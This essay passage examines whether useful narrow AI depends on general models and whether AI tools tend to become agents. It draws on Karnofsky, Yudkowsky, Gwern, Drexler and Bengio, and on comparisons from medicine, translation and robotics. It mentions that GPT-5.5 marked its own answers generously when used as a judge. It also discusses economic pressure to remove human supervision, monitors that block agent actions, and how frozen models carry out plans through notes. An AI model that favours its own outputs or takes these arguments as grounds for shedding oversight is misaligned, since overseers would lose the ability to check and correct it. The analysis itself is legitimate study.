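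Superintelligence might arrive even if the feedback loop is weak. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to it: making general systems larger, finding a new approach to AI, and combining many AI systems into large groups. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, and people could sustain them without help from AI, at least for a while. Evidence of a weak feedback loop would therefore undermine the case for a sudden singularity much more than the case for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues do not predict that the trends will last, and think progress may equally reach the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade.

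## Are narrow systems now built from general ones?

Engineers wrote the control laws of existing autopilots by hand, so those autopilots don't depend on general-purpose models. But in 2026 a company that wants a program to answer doctors' questions or sort parts into bins often starts with a general-purpose model and narrows it to that task. If most new tools start this way, useful narrow AI does depend on general AI. The next question is how capable the general model has to be, and whether that requirement keeps rising.

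### Three ways to make a specialist

The oldest way to build a narrow system is to train a network from scratch on data from the task. Developers choose the inputs and outputs, collect examples, set the network's parameters to random numbers and adjust them until the predictions fit, then test the network on examples they held back. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the state now and six hours ago, then repeats the step with its own predictions to reach ten days. After about four weeks of training on 32 chips, it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein, learned mainly from some 170,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. Neither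 system started as a general-purpose model. The computing was cheap, but collecting the data took decades of public spending, and few fields have such an archive.

Developers adapt a finished general model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples so that its parameters shift towards the task. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, a general model that anyone can download. Google retrained the model's image-reading component on millions of medical images paired with text, and gave the language model further medical training. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a general robot controller that DeepMind adapted to each new task with between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations.

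A common rule of thumb shows how much computing adaptation saves:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with a billion parameters from scratch on 700 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Adapting the trained model with 50 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷, or 14,000 times fewer, though somebody still had to pay for the original training. Adaptation can also damage what the model learned earlier, so developers have to check its general abilities afterwards.

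Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Developers gather typical inputs, run the teacher on them, record its answers, and train the student to reproduce them. If they can see the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer y, they can make the student reduce

loss = −Σ P_teacher(y) × log P_student(y)

Suppose the teacher model gives a photograph of a rash a 70 per cent probability of being eczema, 25 per cent psoriasis and 5 per cent ringworm. The student model learns more from each photograph with these probabilities than with the label "eczema" alone, because they show that psoriasis was a plausible alternative. The student is cheap to run, but developers have to pay for the teacher's answers, and the student may copy the teacher's mistakes.

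A model can shrink only so far. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to compress general language models into small, fast translators, and concludes that extreme compression comes at a cost.

The teacher model can itself be a specialist. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes training a specialist in chemistry or physics on questions and answers alone, then training another model on the reasoning the specialist produces. This improved the second model's results in the specialist's subject.

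### Loukides's case for specialists

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play games, label images, chat and control a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that Gato reached more than half of an expert's score on over 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, thought only scale now separated such systems from AGI.

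Mike Loukides, who co-wrote the 2016 article about a machine that learns to speak from recordings, was unimpressed by Gato. In *Closer to AGI?* (Loukides, 2022), he pointed out that it was generally worse than models that did one thing. Half an expert's score on hundreds of tasks is remarkable for one network, but of little use to someone who needs one task done well. He thought users needed depth in a few areas. For example, a chess program that could explain why it rejected a move would need chess and language rather than 600 abilities.

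Loukides also did not expect scale to fix factual errors. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had written an article about the United Methodist Church that got basic facts wrong. He doubted that training on more general text would help but thought a few gigabytes of church documents probably would. He recommended taking a foundation model, a broad model that serves as a base for others, and training it further for each use. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, already worked this way.

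The resulting product is narrow, but making it still requires a general model. Loukides accepted that, and hoped the base model could be small and cheap. He asked whether it needed to do anything more than parse and write grammatical sentences in a reasonable style. Later results suggest that it does. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two small models by about 17 and 20 per cent over their bases. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in the comparison. This would be hard to explain if a base model supplied only grammar. Its general reasoning seems to contribute a good deal to performance on medical tasks.

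Loukides also asked how many specialised models the world could afford. Suppose a foundation model costs F, adapting it to one use costs a, and training a comparable specialist from scratch costs s. Building n specialists on the foundation is cheaper when

F + n × a < n × s, or n > F / (s − a)

As a hypothetical example, if a foundation model costs $100 million to build, adapting it costs $100,000 per product, and building each product from scratch costs $5 million, the foundation model pays for itself at the 21st product. If its maker lets anyone download it, the developer of a single product can ignore the $100 million.

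That helps to explain why his recipe caught on. *DBES* (2026) describes a common "general-then-specialized" pathway, and gives accuracy, running costs and compliance with industry rules as reasons to specialize. In some robotics research, the word "specialist" now implies that the system was built from a general model. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) uses it for a copy of a generalist fine-tuned for one task. Such copies succeeded in 163 of 180 trials, compared with 154 for the strongest rival.

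### Repetto's bet and Sutton's lesson

Anthony Repetto went further than Loukides in *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, his entry for a 2022 essay prize on the future of AI. He thought AGI was possible and gave better than even odds that researchers would overcome its main remaining obstacles within five to ten years, but he expected it to be a poor product. He bet that, given equal training data, computing power and memory, 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one AGI at any real business or military objective. He argued that the AGI would need longer training and more safety checks because people could ask it to do so many things, and that each answer would have to pass through an enormous network.

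*UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a robotics experiment, comes close to testing this. It trained ten networks to control a simulated robot hand, one for each of ten objects, with 1,000 training updates each. It also trained a single network on all ten objects for 10,000 updates, so the totals matched. The specialist networks succeeded about 94 per cent of the time, while the shared network finished its training at 56 per cent. This favours Repetto, but he had specified equal memory, and ten networks hold ten times as many parameters as one of the same design.

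Training one network on many tasks can also take less work than training one for each task. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), one training run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs to produce a similar improvement, although the single-task networks ended up slightly better on average. Repetto's bet looks weakest where tasks overlap, because a thousand specialized language systems trained separately would each have to learn English.

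In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument on the other side, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He described the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Programs that relied on search or learning overtook these programs once computing became cheap enough.

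In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton uses "general" to describe a method, not the range of tasks a system can do, so his lesson also applies to narrow AI, though people sometimes cite the essay against it. One of his successful examples is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which could only play chess. The weather model GraphCast also fits his lesson, since it learned from past records instead of calculating with the equations of physics, and it only forecasts weather.

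Sutton's argument does bear on Repetto's bet in another way. Repetto held resources equal, while Sutton complained that researchers plan as if computing power were constant when it keeps growing. Both could be right, since a specialist may beat a general model on this year's budget and lose to one trained on a much larger budget two years later.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a narrow system built from a general one. The company specialised o1, a general reasoning model with a rating of 1673 on the contest site CodeForces, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It trained the model further on programming problems and added a human-designed strategy. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs, scored the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. Its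 CodeForces rating rose to 2214, and it scored 213 out of 600 points at the olympiad.

OpenAI then tested o3, a later general model with more reinforcement learning and none of the special strategy. It reached a rating of 2724 and scored about 396 on the same olympiad problems, where a gold medal required roughly 360. It had learned some useful tricks on its own, such as writing a slow but simple solution and checking the fast one against it. This clearly supports Sutton's view over hand-made strategy, but it does not show that breadth helped, because o3's extra training may have improved its programming directly.

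### Specialists and generalists in medicine

Medicine has had the most comparisons, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes two from the summer of 2026 that reached opposite conclusions. In one, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two specialised clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. The general models did better both on 500 benchmark questions, marked by a panel of three AI models, and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, marked by physicians.

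The general models' training data may have included the benchmark's questions and answers, which could have inflated their scores. One of the journal's reviewers found "fundamental flaws" in the original version, according to the published *Peer Review File* (2026), and the researchers added the real questions in response to reviewers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the team had earlier sought access to its software for a competing product. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures.

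In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Each physician judged answers to questions in his or her own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about as often as they won, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. But the 620 questions came from doctors who use OpenEvidence, and the company helped run the survey and paid the physicians. On questions from an outside benchmark, OpenEvidence's advantage on accuracy fell to 14 points.

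Neither study settles the matter. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to careful tailoring for its users, and do not conclude that general models can't do the job. The doctors Spichak interviewed sensibly divide the work between the two kinds of system. Adam Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

MedGemma allows a cleaner comparison because its base model is known. Sellergren and colleagues tested it against that model and against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025.

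| Test (score out of 100) | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B, its base | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-rays from a collection not used in training | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |

Medical training improved every score. MedGemma beat the larger general model on three of the four kinds of image, but lost on skin photographs and on written questions. This may reflect general models' training data, since the internet has plenty of medical text and pictures of rashes but fewer labelled retinas. Some of MedGemma's lead on slides and retinas comes from training on other examples from the same collections. *PsychiatryBench* found a similar division in psychiatry, where MedGemma was strong at classifying disorders but weaker than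 the best general models at planning treatment.

Specialized models do best with data that the internet lacks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built Lang1, a family of models trained partly on NYU Langone's patient records, and tested it on predictions such as which patients would return within 30 days. A one-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned for these tasks, beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. Oermann is an author of this paper too. The two papers do not contradict each other, because a model can learn what heart failure is from textbooks, but not which of one hospital's patients came back.

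Lang1 also shows how hard it is to avoid general training data when a task involves language. Its developers trained it from scratch, but 627 billion of its 707 billion training tokens came from the internet. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* fine-tunes MacBERT, a general model of Chinese text, to sort patients' requests. The resulting model has only 0.1 billion parameters but beat two untuned models with 7 billion each.

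A lead gained through specialised training can be short-lived. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small clinical models easily beat general models that were given only instructions and a few examples. By February 2026, *LiveMedBench* (2026) found general models consistently ahead of medical ones, though the medical models did well for their size. In *Medmarks* (2026), a medical model still led Qwen3 30B, a newer general model, by 0.476 to 0.413 on open-ended tasks, but had fallen just behind, by 0.552 to 0.559, on tasks that a computer could mark.

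Such results don't prove that specialising is futile. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* cautions that medical and general models also differ in size and age, so a general model may win only because it is newer and bigger. The same problem affects *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), in which 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent on questions about scientific experiments and four specialist science models averaged 25.0 per cent.

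### Translation, proteins and robots

Specialised translation systems still have an advantage in less common languages and technical texts. Human judges preferred the specialised systems in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) to the strongest alternative in 44 of 57 language pairs, with the largest gains in translation into languages that have little text. In a 2026 competition on English–Turkish scientific texts, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting technical terms in translations, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*. Both models were well behind human experts.

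*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank translation systems, and general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 came near the top. Such rankings call for some caution. When Feng and colleagues had AI models mark the medical answers, the models' rankings usually matched the physicians' on the best system but differed on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 gave its own answers notably generous marks.

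*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general science model with a biology specialist on protein tasks, with both trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.1 against the specialist's 2.6 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.7 against 19.8 at predicting what an enzyme does. A score of 2.6 suggests that the specialist had barely learned the task, so the result is little evidence about how a good specialist would compare. The tasks also test predictions of what proteins do, so the result doesn't diminish AlphaFold's achievement in predicting their shape.

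The most striking result for general models comes from robot control. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, software that connects general models to robot arms. The model receives camera images, writes and runs code, moves the arm and reassesses its actions after each movement. It receives no demonstrations or ready-made skills such as grasping. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 49.2 and 42.9 per cent for the leading specialists of two common types. In 108 trials on real robots, AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 104 times, while the specialists FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 succeeded 49 and 30 times.

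The general model was much slower. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of reasoning, while FLUX 3 Action's took 44. It could also clear a robot error and continue, whereas an error ended the specialists' trials. Without this advantage, it still succeeded 94 times. π0.5 started as a small general model of images and text, so one of the comparisons was between adapting a small general model and running a large one directly.

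These comparisons suggest that a narrow system can do without a general model when its task has a large archive of data and requires little language or common sense. Weather forecasting is the clearest case. When the task involves understanding instructions, reading notes or handling unfamiliar objects, developers nearly always start from a general model or use one unchanged.

### Today's models or ever stronger ones?

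A narrow tool with a fixed standard needs a general model good enough to meet that standard, but it does not need the general model to keep improving. If all research on stronger general models stopped tomorrow, a hospital with a copy of MedGemma could keep using it, and MedGemma's developers could still train it on next year's drugs. Gemma 3, the model MedGemma is built on, came out in March 2025 and was well behind the best models by late 2026, but it is still a workable base for a tool that reads X-rays.

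For some tasks, though, a good enough base has appeared only recently. On RoboLab-120, AMP1 succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 82.8 per cent with Opus 5.5. Stopping at Opus 4.5, on the grounds that useful robots didn't need anything stronger, would have given up most of that improvement. Nobody can say in advance which other tasks also need a stronger base.

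Once a model passes the threshold, other improvements can matter more. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 135 of Opus 5.5's 206 failures on the standard instructions to flaws in the test itself, such as objects too wide for the gripper or a checker that rejected correct results. A stronger model would have little left to gain on those instructions. The remaining obstacle is speed, so they suggest training compact models on AMP1's experience, which is distillation.

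The system also improved without any change to the general model's parameters. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 26.4 to 84.1 per cent after it practised each task and kept notes and code from its attempts. The notes helped weaker models too. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 19.8 per cent with notes from its own practice and 42.7 per cent with those Opus had written. Narrow tools could therefore still improve considerably if general research stopped.

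Competition makes narrow systems look more dependent on general ones than they are. A company that sells answers to doctors has to match its rivals, so it must improve its product whenever somebody releases a better general model. OpenAI's olympiad system was out of date within months, though it wrote programs just as well as before. Firms therefore have a good reason to want ever stronger models. Their customers have less reason, because the tools they already use would still work, though not as well as newer ones.

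### Chips, methods, people and money

Even a tool that needs no general model may help people build one. The clearest example is the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and demonstrated it mainly on translation, a narrow task. The graphics chips that made deep learning practical were designed for video games. Nobody working on either had to be interested in AGI, and it would have been hard to predict which narrow advance would turn out to have general uses.

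Specialists can also be used to train general systems. *SEAgent* (2025), which describes a program that learns to operate other software, first tried training one agent on several applications at once, but it did worse than agents trained on one application each. *SEAgent* then trained the specialists first, used records of their successes to train a single generalist, and let that practise on all the applications. The generalist then outperformed the specialists combined. *UniDex-ViTac* did much the same with its ten robot controllers and got a general controller that succeeded 68 per cent of the time. The specialists still did better, but they had information from the simulator that a real robot would lack. Repetto's thousand narrow networks could likewise be used to train the kind of general system he wanted to do without.

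Building narrow systems can both support work on general ones and take chips and staff away from it. GraphCast ran on the same family of Google chips as the company's general models, and every customer for AI chips helps to pay for the next design. But a chip can't train a chatbot while it is being used to forecast the weather. GraphCast used only 32 chips for four weeks, too little to matter either way, and a conventional autopilot needs no AI chips. Several of MedGemma's developers had also worked on Gemma 3, so skills evidently transfer easily between the two kinds of work, though those people could not work on a stronger general model while they were working on X-rays.

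How a company builds a narrow system affects how much it pays general AI laboratories. A robot firm that used AMP1 would pay one for every task, since Opus 5.5 needed about 35 calls per attempt on RoboLab-120. If the firm distilled the skill into its own small model, most of those payments would stop. A developer who adapts a downloaded model may pay its maker nothing, and one who trains from scratch may be spending money that would otherwise have gone to a general laboratory. If a translation company with annual revenue of $10 million spent 15 per cent of it on renting a general model, it would pay the model's maker $1.5 million a year. Switching to its own small model would cut that to almost nothing.

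Such sums are small beside what investors put into the leading laboratories, but they may influence those investors. Each successful product that runs on a rented general model is evidence that general models sell, which makes the next, larger one easier to finance. A weather model trained from scratch provides no such evidence. Buyers who want narrow tools without funding the race to build stronger general models therefore have some choice, at least where a small or downloadable model is good enough.

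## Do useful tools turn into agents?

Whether useful tools tend to turn into agents depends partly on incentives. A hospital or a translation company can often choose how to build its own narrow software, but it has no control over what its rivals sell. If customers prefer software that books a flight to software that only lists flights, somebody will build the booking software, whether or not they are interested in superintelligence.

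### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He thought such AI could instead work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

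According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The tool then describes A to the user, with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries A out. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so they could leave the execution out. Even an AGI built this way would be, in his words, "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

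He answered some likely objections. If a tool needed more data, it could report what it needed and why, and people could stop checking routine requests once these had proved reliable. If people wanted to use a tool to improve itself, they could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought the remedy was security against reckless people. In his answer about data, he seems to have conceded more than he noticed, because a tool gradually becomes an agent as its owners keep dropping checks.

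Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that most software gives no advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people think of software as making suggestions because they notice the programs that do. In other software, programmers usually find that asking for human advice isn't worthwhile.

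Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a very capable planner's advice. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move would have been a search through an enormous number of positions. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, its users could not tell by reading the sequence whether it would work. Programmers could make the planner favour plans that its users understand and like, but it would then favour whatever explanation pleased those users, whether or not it was true.

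Yudkowsky's most interesting example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. A planner that did better than humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Recursive self-improvement depends on those skills, and a system could have them while only answering questions. Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might still be the best design, but he denied that it was obviously the best or that it would be much easier to make safe.

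Both men treated the choice as one between advising and acting, but a system's breadth is just as important.

| | Waits for a person to decide | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded task | Route planner, runway-overrun warning | Stability control, Autoland |
| Many open-ended tasks | Chatbot that only answers questions | Assistant that sends emails, books and buys |

By Karnofsky's test, Autoland is an agent, because it picks an airport and flies there without waiting for approval. But it can do nothing else, and it's no closer to superintelligence than a route planner. Yudkowsky's stability control belongs in the same box. His examples show that software often acts without asking, which is different from showing that it takes on more and more kinds of work. A push towards general agents, in the bottom right of the table, needs an incentive for breadth as well as for independence.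 (Anthony Aguirre's proposed legal limits apply to that combination when the system is also highly capable.)

### What it costs to wait for people

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known as Gwern, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools at making money and at thinking. The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, the same limit that keeps faster coding from making research much faster:

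greatest possible speed-up = total time / time the human step takes

Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to draft a reply to a customer and an employee takes ten minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes 10.1 minutes, nearly all of it spent on checking. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. In high-frequency trading, where a competitor may act within microseconds, a firm that waited for human approval would lose nearly every trade.

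Gwern adds that people mostly want results and accept advice as a substitute. For example, people use Google Maps to reach a destination, and most would rather get there without having to drive.

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings. This is good evidence that supervision can lose its value, but chess has fixed rules, a bad move hurts nobody, and the human partners could step back gradually while everyone watched the results.

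Gwern extends the point to airliners, where human error causes most accidents, and doubts that pilots make flights safer on balance. The accident record alone doesn't justify that doubt, because it includes crashes that pilots caused but leaves out most of those they prevented. The related point that people get worse at a job they rarely have to do is more convincing. A supervisor who approves a thousand good decisions may be poorly prepared to catch a bad one, so keeping a person nominally in charge can cost money without adding much safety.

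According to the essay, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This leaves open how often other forces outweigh that pressure.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that a system able to choose what to look at, which data to collect and how long to think should learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it.

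A toy problem shows how large the advantage can be. A chemist wants to know the temperature at which a compound breaks down, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. She wants the answer to within a fraction ε (epsilon) of that range, here 1/1,000, or one degree. The number of tests she needs is roughly

- 1/ε = 1,000 if she tests temperatures at random
- log₂(1/ε) ≈ 10 if each test depends on the last

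In the second case, she starts at 500 degrees. If the compound survives, she tries 750, and each result halves the remaining range. Real problems are rarely this simple, and in the experiments Gwern cites, choosing data well often improves efficiency by roughly half.

AlphaGo, Gwern's best-known example, first learned to predict the moves in human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had reached. The essay lists many other choices that help a network, such as which training examples to use, how to set its hyperparameters and which parts of an input to focus on.

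The word "action" is used too broadly here. A translation network gives more weight to some words of a sentence than others, but this choice affects only its own calculation. AlphaGo chose its practice games during training, but the finished program could only play Go. Most of these examples show that trial and error can make a better product, but that product may still be as limited as an autopilot.

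Gwern's case is stronger for systems that have to find things out while people are using them. An assistant that can search the web, open a file and run a test will answer many questions better than one that relies only on what it learned in training. The robot software AMP1 succeeded partly because it checked the result of each movement before choosing the next. It would be hard to get the same performance from a program that wrote out the whole sequence of movements in advance for a person to approve.

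Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever some action would help. This is correct about performance if the agent has learned when not to act. But a buyer also needs evidence that it has learned this, and that evidence can cost far more than the extra performance is worth. For example, an autopilot that could also rewrite the airline's schedule would be more capable but much harder to certify.

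### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler made the fullest case that advanced AI need not be a general agent. Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and called each such job a service. No single service needs every ability, so a large collection of services could do nearly all of a society's useful work, as long as the society could develop new ones on demand. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

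Drexler's main example was translation. A translator takes in text, puts out text, and then stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would improve its translations, so the best translator might know more about the world than any person does. Yet its developers would train it only to produce good translations at low cost, and this training would penalise any computing it used for other plans. Drexler therefore thought that stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes a system more focused, leaving it no spare capacity for plans such as world domination.

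This directly answers the idea that superhuman knowledge must bring superhuman ambition. It works best for jobs with a clear end. Running a company or a military campaign has no clear end, and what counts as success may only become clear years later. Drexler would divide such work into smaller services, such as forecasting and proposing plans, and let people choose between the proposals. That raises Gwern's question about cost again, because the people who choose may be the slowest part of the process.

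Drexler's other main idea was to separate the process that develops AI from the products it makes. A translation service doesn't need to be able to develop better translators. A development centre can do that with far more data and computing power, and test the new version thoroughly before releasing it. Self-driving cars already worked roughly this way, with fleets sending driving data to a central site where engineers trained the next version. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". Aviation regulators likewise ask developers to freeze a model in service and retrain it on the ground.

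He nevertheless expected AI to automate AI research. He argued that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, they can automate the human tasks in AI research too. This had already begun by 2019, when software could search for better network designs and training rules, though people still had to define what it should search. Each task that AI takes over speeds up the development of AI for the next. People would move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.

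In this picture, improvement is spread across many tools and no individual system rewrites itself, much as a research community makes progress today without any researcher redesigning their own brain. Drexler thought basic research could run quickly with little supervision, because a better training method has no direct effect on the world. Products would need close human guidance, but developers would provide it anyway to make something people wanted.

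Drexler thus only partly supports the view that useful tools lead nowhere near a singularity. He denied that building useful AI pushes people towards self-modifying agents, but he expected it to lead to superhuman ability at nearly everything. He titled one chapter "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion". On his account, the autopilot and the translator could stay as bounded as they are now while the laboratories that make them became superintelligent as a whole.

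He also admitted that his services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He saw no clear line between services and agents, and he thought somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of it. He hoped that by then superhuman services would help people contain the agents.

### Where the services model is weakest

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found the model plausible in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, but raised several doubts. Some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need the common sense people get from broad experience of the world. Agents might be easier to train than services, for example if they could practise in a simulated world. Thinking may also involve acting, since a person working on a hard problem decides which books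 to read and whose advice to seek.

The first of these doubts has turned out differently from what either man might have expected. Developers did produce broad common sense, mainly by training models to predict text, and the resulting models could answer questions without being much of an agent. In 2019 Alexander noted that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems and saw no reason to combine such different skills, but general-purpose models now translate, write code and plan holidays. Drexler's picture of many separate specialized systems therefore looks dated. His claim that broad knowledge can serve a bounded task has held up well, since a company can use a general model purely as a translator.

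Alexander's doubt about thinking and acting is more serious now that models do much of their best work by searching, running programs and reacting to what they find. He also suspected that people would eventually build agents simply because services were less effective, and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler would reply that a service can include agents for particular tasks, and that nobody gains much by making them open-ended and self-modifying. This protects his theory but concedes a lot, because an agent that runs a customer's errands also counts as a service under this definition.

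Alexander misread one part of Drexler's argument. He wrote that fully automating AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice, but Drexler expected it to result naturally from ordinary efforts to speed research up. Current practice at the leading laboratories is much closer to what Drexler described.

### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Drexler wanted to keep AI safe by giving each system a bounded job, whereas Scientist AI could cover every subject but would have no goals of its own.

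The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data and works out how probable each is. The other answers questions by weighing what all the theories imply:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose there are two theories of how a drug works. One has a probability of 70 per cent and implies a 90 per cent chance that the drug will help a patient. The other has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 20 per cent chance. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. It would give this answer whether or not people liked it, because its training would not reward it for what they did next. If the training works as intended, this avoids Yudkowsky's worry about explanations chosen to please.

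Bengio proposed using such a system to help human scientists and to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high. This is similar to the run-time monitor from aviation, but much harder to build because it would have to recognise harm in general. If it worked, it would weaken the economic argument for removing supervision, because an automatic check takes far less time than a human one.

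The proposal does not remove the incentive to build agents. Anyone with access to a good enough Scientist AI could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A few lines of ordinary software could repeat these steps automatically. Karnofsky's tool has the same weakness, because the instruction it lacks, to carry out the chosen action, is the easiest one to write.

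### Can a frozen network carry out a plan?

Anthony Repetto, who in 2022 expected a thousand narrow networks to do better than one AGI, thought a simple barrier kept tools from becoming agents. Companies freeze a network's parameters before they release it, so it cannot form new memories. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* concludes that a frozen network can't follow a plan with several stages because it can't tell which stages it has completed. It can only answer one prompt after another, so it could never develop a strategy to stop people from turning it off.

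The premise is right and the conclusion is wrong. A network needs to know what it has already done, but that knowledge can be in its input instead of its parameters. An agent built on a frozen model repeats two steps:

action = f(θ, notes)

new notes = notes + action + result

Here θ (theta) is the network's parameters, which never change, and f is the calculation the network performs. Suppose someone asks an agent to fill a volunteer's shift on Saturday. The model reads the request and writes to Ana. When Ana replies that she is busy, the surrounding software adds her reply to the notes. The model then reads the request again, along with the notes, and writes to Ben. An incoming email or a timer can start the next step, so nobody has to type a new prompt.

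AMP1 works this way, with each call to its general model using the results of earlier calls. Notes from practice made the same frozen model far more successful at two-armed tasks. A frozen network can therefore carry out a plan with many stages and get much better at a job.

Part of Repetto's idea is right. A model that receives each question with no record of the past cannot keep track of a plan. A company could delete the notes after every task or limit the number of steps, and people can read notes far more easily than parameters. These safeguards would help, but they depend on the software around the model and take away some of what makes an agent useful.

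Freezing a model is also less reassuring to a regulator if the model keeps notes. The FAA distinguishes learned from learning systems on the assumption that fixed parameters mean fixed behaviour. But a frozen model with growing notes may behave very differently in its second month than in its first. If an aircraft used such a model, the developer would have to treat the notes as part of the version that needs approval.

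Repetto also predicted that prompted, task-focused systems would do almost everything people feel comfortable letting AI do, so nobody would bother with AGI. This prediction depends more on customers than on engineering.

### What people bought in 2025 and 2026

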